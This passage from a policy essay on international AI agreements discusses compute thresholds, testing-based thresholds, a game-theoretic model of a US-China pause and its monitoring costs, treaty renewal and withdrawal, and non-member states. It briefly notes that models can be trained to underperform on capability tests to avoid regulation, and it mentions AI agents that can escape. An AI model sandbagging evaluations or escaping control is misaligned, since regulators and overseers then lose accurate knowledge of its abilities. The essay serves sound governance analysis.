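The last row is probably too pessimistic, because efficiency gains seem to be smaller for small training runs. But at the middle rate, a developer could reach the dangerous ability with 1 percent of the computing power that triggers the rule, using as many chips as MIRI's draft treaty would leave unmonitored. *The Closing Window* (2026) draws the same conclusion for treaties generally. Regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold, and limits on computing power would probably stop working altogether if a single consumer chip were enough to reach that ability.

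A training threshold also does not account for capability gained after training. A model can often give better answers if it computes for longer on each question, and *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that this is now the main source of new capability at the frontier. Two models with identical training can therefore have very different capabilities, depending on how much their owners spend on running them.

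A fixed threshold also eventually covers too many harmless models. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed the EU's threshold within months. The AI Act gives the European Commission the power to update the threshold, and experts and EU governments had urged it to do so, but the Commission had not committed to an update.

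### Thresholds that follow tested capability

The obvious remedy is to regulate models according to what they can do. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes the safety frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already have, in which certain dangerous abilities trigger stronger security and limits on release. The EU's AI Act partly allows this approach too, since the Commission can classify a model as posing a systemic risk based on its capabilities, even if its training compute was below the law's threshold.

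Tests can't entirely replace computing power as the trigger for regulation. A regulator can apply a compute threshold before training starts, but can test a model only once some version of it exists. Developers can also train a model to do badly on a test if a high score would bring them extra duties. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds that tests miss dangers nobody has thought of. It proposes keeping a compute threshold as the trigger and using test results to adjust that threshold.

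An agreement could regularly update its compute threshold to match test results. The parties would choose a set of tests and a score that should bring a model under the rules. Every six months, a technical group would look for the smallest training run that had reached that score and set the threshold slightly below it. If the score were 145 on Epoch AI's index, the threshold would now have to be below 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations, because DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 146 with about that much compute. A threshold of 4 × 10²⁴ would also cover OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which took 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations but scored only 141. OpenAI could then submit the model's test results to have the heavier duties lifted.

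The two governments would still argue about which tests to use, and they would have to replace the tests once models could pass them all. These disputes would be manageable under a rule on testing and reporting, but much harder to settle if the threshold determined which models a country may build.

### A pause with a clock

Promises to restrain capability have a further problem, even if everyone complies. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models an agreement between two countries to pause frontier AI. Gan uses the model to test proposals such as Plan A, in which the United States and China would pause in 2035 and restart in 2040.

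In the model, a follower starts six months behind a leader. The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. This learning closes about 10.6 percent of the gap each month and at first accounts for 81 percent of the follower's progress. If the leader stops, the follower soon has less to learn from it, so catching up takes 12 months instead of six.

Suppose both countries pause, but the follower secretly resumes. The leader must discover this and restart before the follower overtakes it. Gan calls the available time the response window, which is the follower's catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart.

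The window shrinks during the pause because both countries keep acquiring chips. Gan assumes that their computing power doubles every six months. A secret project that starts later begins from the same model but has more chips, so it catches up faster. The window is 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two years.

Gan then asks whether the countries would pay for enough monitoring. In the main example, each country gets:

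- 2.5 if both pause;
- 3.2 if it breaks out and its rival doesn't respond in time;
- 1.0 if both race;
- 0.6 if it waits while its rival advances.

A country that cheats gets 1.0 if its rival catches it in time and 3.2 otherwise. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of getting caught reaches (3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1.0), or about 32 percent. If monitoring would reveal a secret project m times a month on average, and the window is w months, the chance of catching it in time is:

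1 − e^(−m × w)

To reach 32 percent, m must be at least 0.383 ÷ w. Monitoring costs each country 27 × m, and neither will accept a cost above 1.5, its gain from a joint pause over a race. The necessary monitoring costs about 0.86 at the start, which both countries accept, but 1.8 after two years, which both refuse. The cost reaches 1.5 at month 18.9, when the window has shrunk to 6.9 months.

Other assumptions change the date considerably:

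| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research, with verification | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

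Matched safety research makes the joint pause safer, so each country gains more by keeping it. The figure for cheaper monitoring is limited by the example's assumption of a 36-month pause. After month 31.8, the planned restart would come before the follower could catch up.

### How far to trust the dates

Gan presents the numbers as an illustration rather than a forecast. The values governments put on each outcome and the cost of monitoring are invented. The model assumes that monitoring never raises a false alarm, that both countries see its findings, and that a country that finds cheating will restart. It includes the financial cost of monitoring but not the military secrets inspectors might learn. It also treats being overtaken as a decisive loss, although in the main scenario the leader would still reach the final stage of AI development first.

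The results are sensitive to these choices. The example assumes a race is moderately dangerous. Gan also uses the much higher risks of the underlying scenario, where a race leads to catastrophe 80 percent of the time. With those risks, the leader would at first prefer to keep waiting even after catching the follower cheating, and cooperation is possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

According to Epoch AI's figures, new computing capacity worldwide doubles every nine months, which is slower than Gan assumes and would give a pause more time. A pause might also slow this growth by leading companies to buy fewer chips. Negotiators could slow it deliberately by limiting new chips as well as training, if they could count the chips reliably.

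How long American laboratories could pause before China caught up depends partly on how much Chinese progress relies on distilling American models. If it relies mostly on distillation, it would slow soon after the pause began. China would catch up sooner if its developers are right that their own work matters more. When Gan reduces learning from the leader to 41 percent of the follower's initial progress, catch-up time falls from 12 months to 7.6 and cooperation ends after month 2.5. An American government that believes its own claim that China relies mostly on distillation should therefore be somewhat more willing to try a pause.

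Gan's pause covers each country's whole frontier programme. A military exclusion would defeat it, because a government could legally resume training in a military data centre.

The spread of AI capability has much less effect on how long promises to test models or report accidents can last, because having more chips doesn't make skipping a test more rewarding. These promises can last for many years if someone keeps the tests and thresholds up to date.

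### How long the terms should last

The commitments in an agreement therefore need to last for different lengths of time. A duty to report accidents could be permanent, with a yearly technical review, but a limit on capability should probably have a short fixed term.

Gan's figures suggest another advantage of short terms. At the start of a pause, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, so it could not overtake the leader during an 11-month pause even if it cheated unnoticed. It could still narrow the gap, and a second pause would have to be shorter, because after a year the follower could catch up in 8.6 months. But each renewal gives both governments a chance to demand concessions on other issues, such as tariffs, and if renewals were frequent, companies would keep preparing for the restart.

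Reviews work only if they lead to changes, and the European Commission's hesitation over its threshold suggests that officials may leave an outdated number alone even when they are free to change it. It would be better for the technical group's new threshold to take effect unless a party objects within, say, 60 days. The Montreal Protocol goes further and lets a two-thirds vote tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers. The tighter limits then bind every member without a new treaty. The United States and China are unlikely to accept being outvoted, but they might accept a rule that requires them to object openly if they want to block a change.

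START required six months' notice of withdrawal, which gave the other side time to prepare. But withdrawing on six months' notice would be far too slow if it were a country's only response to cheating. In Gan's example, adding six months to the 6.9-month limit makes 12.9 months, which is longer than the window even at the start, so the pause could never hold. An agreement that restrains capability therefore needs a separate right to suspend its limits within days of a confirmed breach. The six-month notice can still apply to a country that changes its mind.

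For testing and reporting, a long notice period before withdrawal is mostly harmless and could be useful. A government that had to continue reporting accidents for a year after announcing its withdrawal would keep the channel open through a typical diplomatic quarrel.

### Two powers first or many at once?

Starting with an agreement between the United States and China is faster than negotiating with many countries at once, and it covers most of the companies that can train frontier models. The two governments can also agree on sensitive details that they would not discuss in front of a hundred others. However, countries that had no say in the rules may see little reason to adopt them later, and a two-party agreement ends as soon as either party leaves.

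Starting with many countries would give the rules more legitimacy and reach the people who use and adapt models. It would also take longer, which is a problem because AI capability spreads quickly. With open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, several generations of them could be released while diplomats negotiated the text.

An agreement can combine the two approaches by giving countries different duties. The United States and China could begin with testing and security duties for their own developers, while any country could join the reporting system at once. The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents was open to all states and needed the consent of only three to enter into force. Another country would take on the testing and security duties when one of its companies first trained a model above the threshold. The Council of Europe's AI convention requires unanimous consent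 before an outside country can join. An AI safety agreement should not have this rule, because a single member could then keep out a country with an important laboratory.

### Do states outside the agreement make it pointless?

If a dozen countries stay out of an agreement, a developer can move to one of them, or a new laboratory there can build what the members have agreed not to build. This is a strong objection to limits on capability. Even if the United States and China fully observed a pause, another developer might catch up within a couple of years, and falling training costs would shorten that time. A long pause would need nearly every country to join.

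The spread of AI capability does less to undermine duties to test models and report accidents. If an American laboratory discovers that its agents can escape and fixes the fault, people everywhere are safer, even if agents from a laboratory in a third country remain a danger. Safeguards against bioweapons are an intermediate case, because they work only until someone publishes an equally capable model without them. The months gained are valuable only if governments use them to prepare.

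Countries outside an agreement also depend on its members, which weakens the objection. Many would need chips from members' suppliers, rented computing in members' data centres or answers from members' models. The forecasts for Zhipu and Moonshot suggest that cutting off this help could slow even China's leading developers. Access to members' markets could also give these countries a reason to join. This leverage will weaken as chips and algorithms improve, so members should use it early.

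An agreement that excludes military uses does not cover its members' own armed forces. They can buy the best models, adapt open-weight ones for less than 1 percent of the original training cost, and get chips from their own governments. A small state outside the agreement would usually have to catch up before it could build a frontier model, but an exempt military in the United States or China could start from the newest one.
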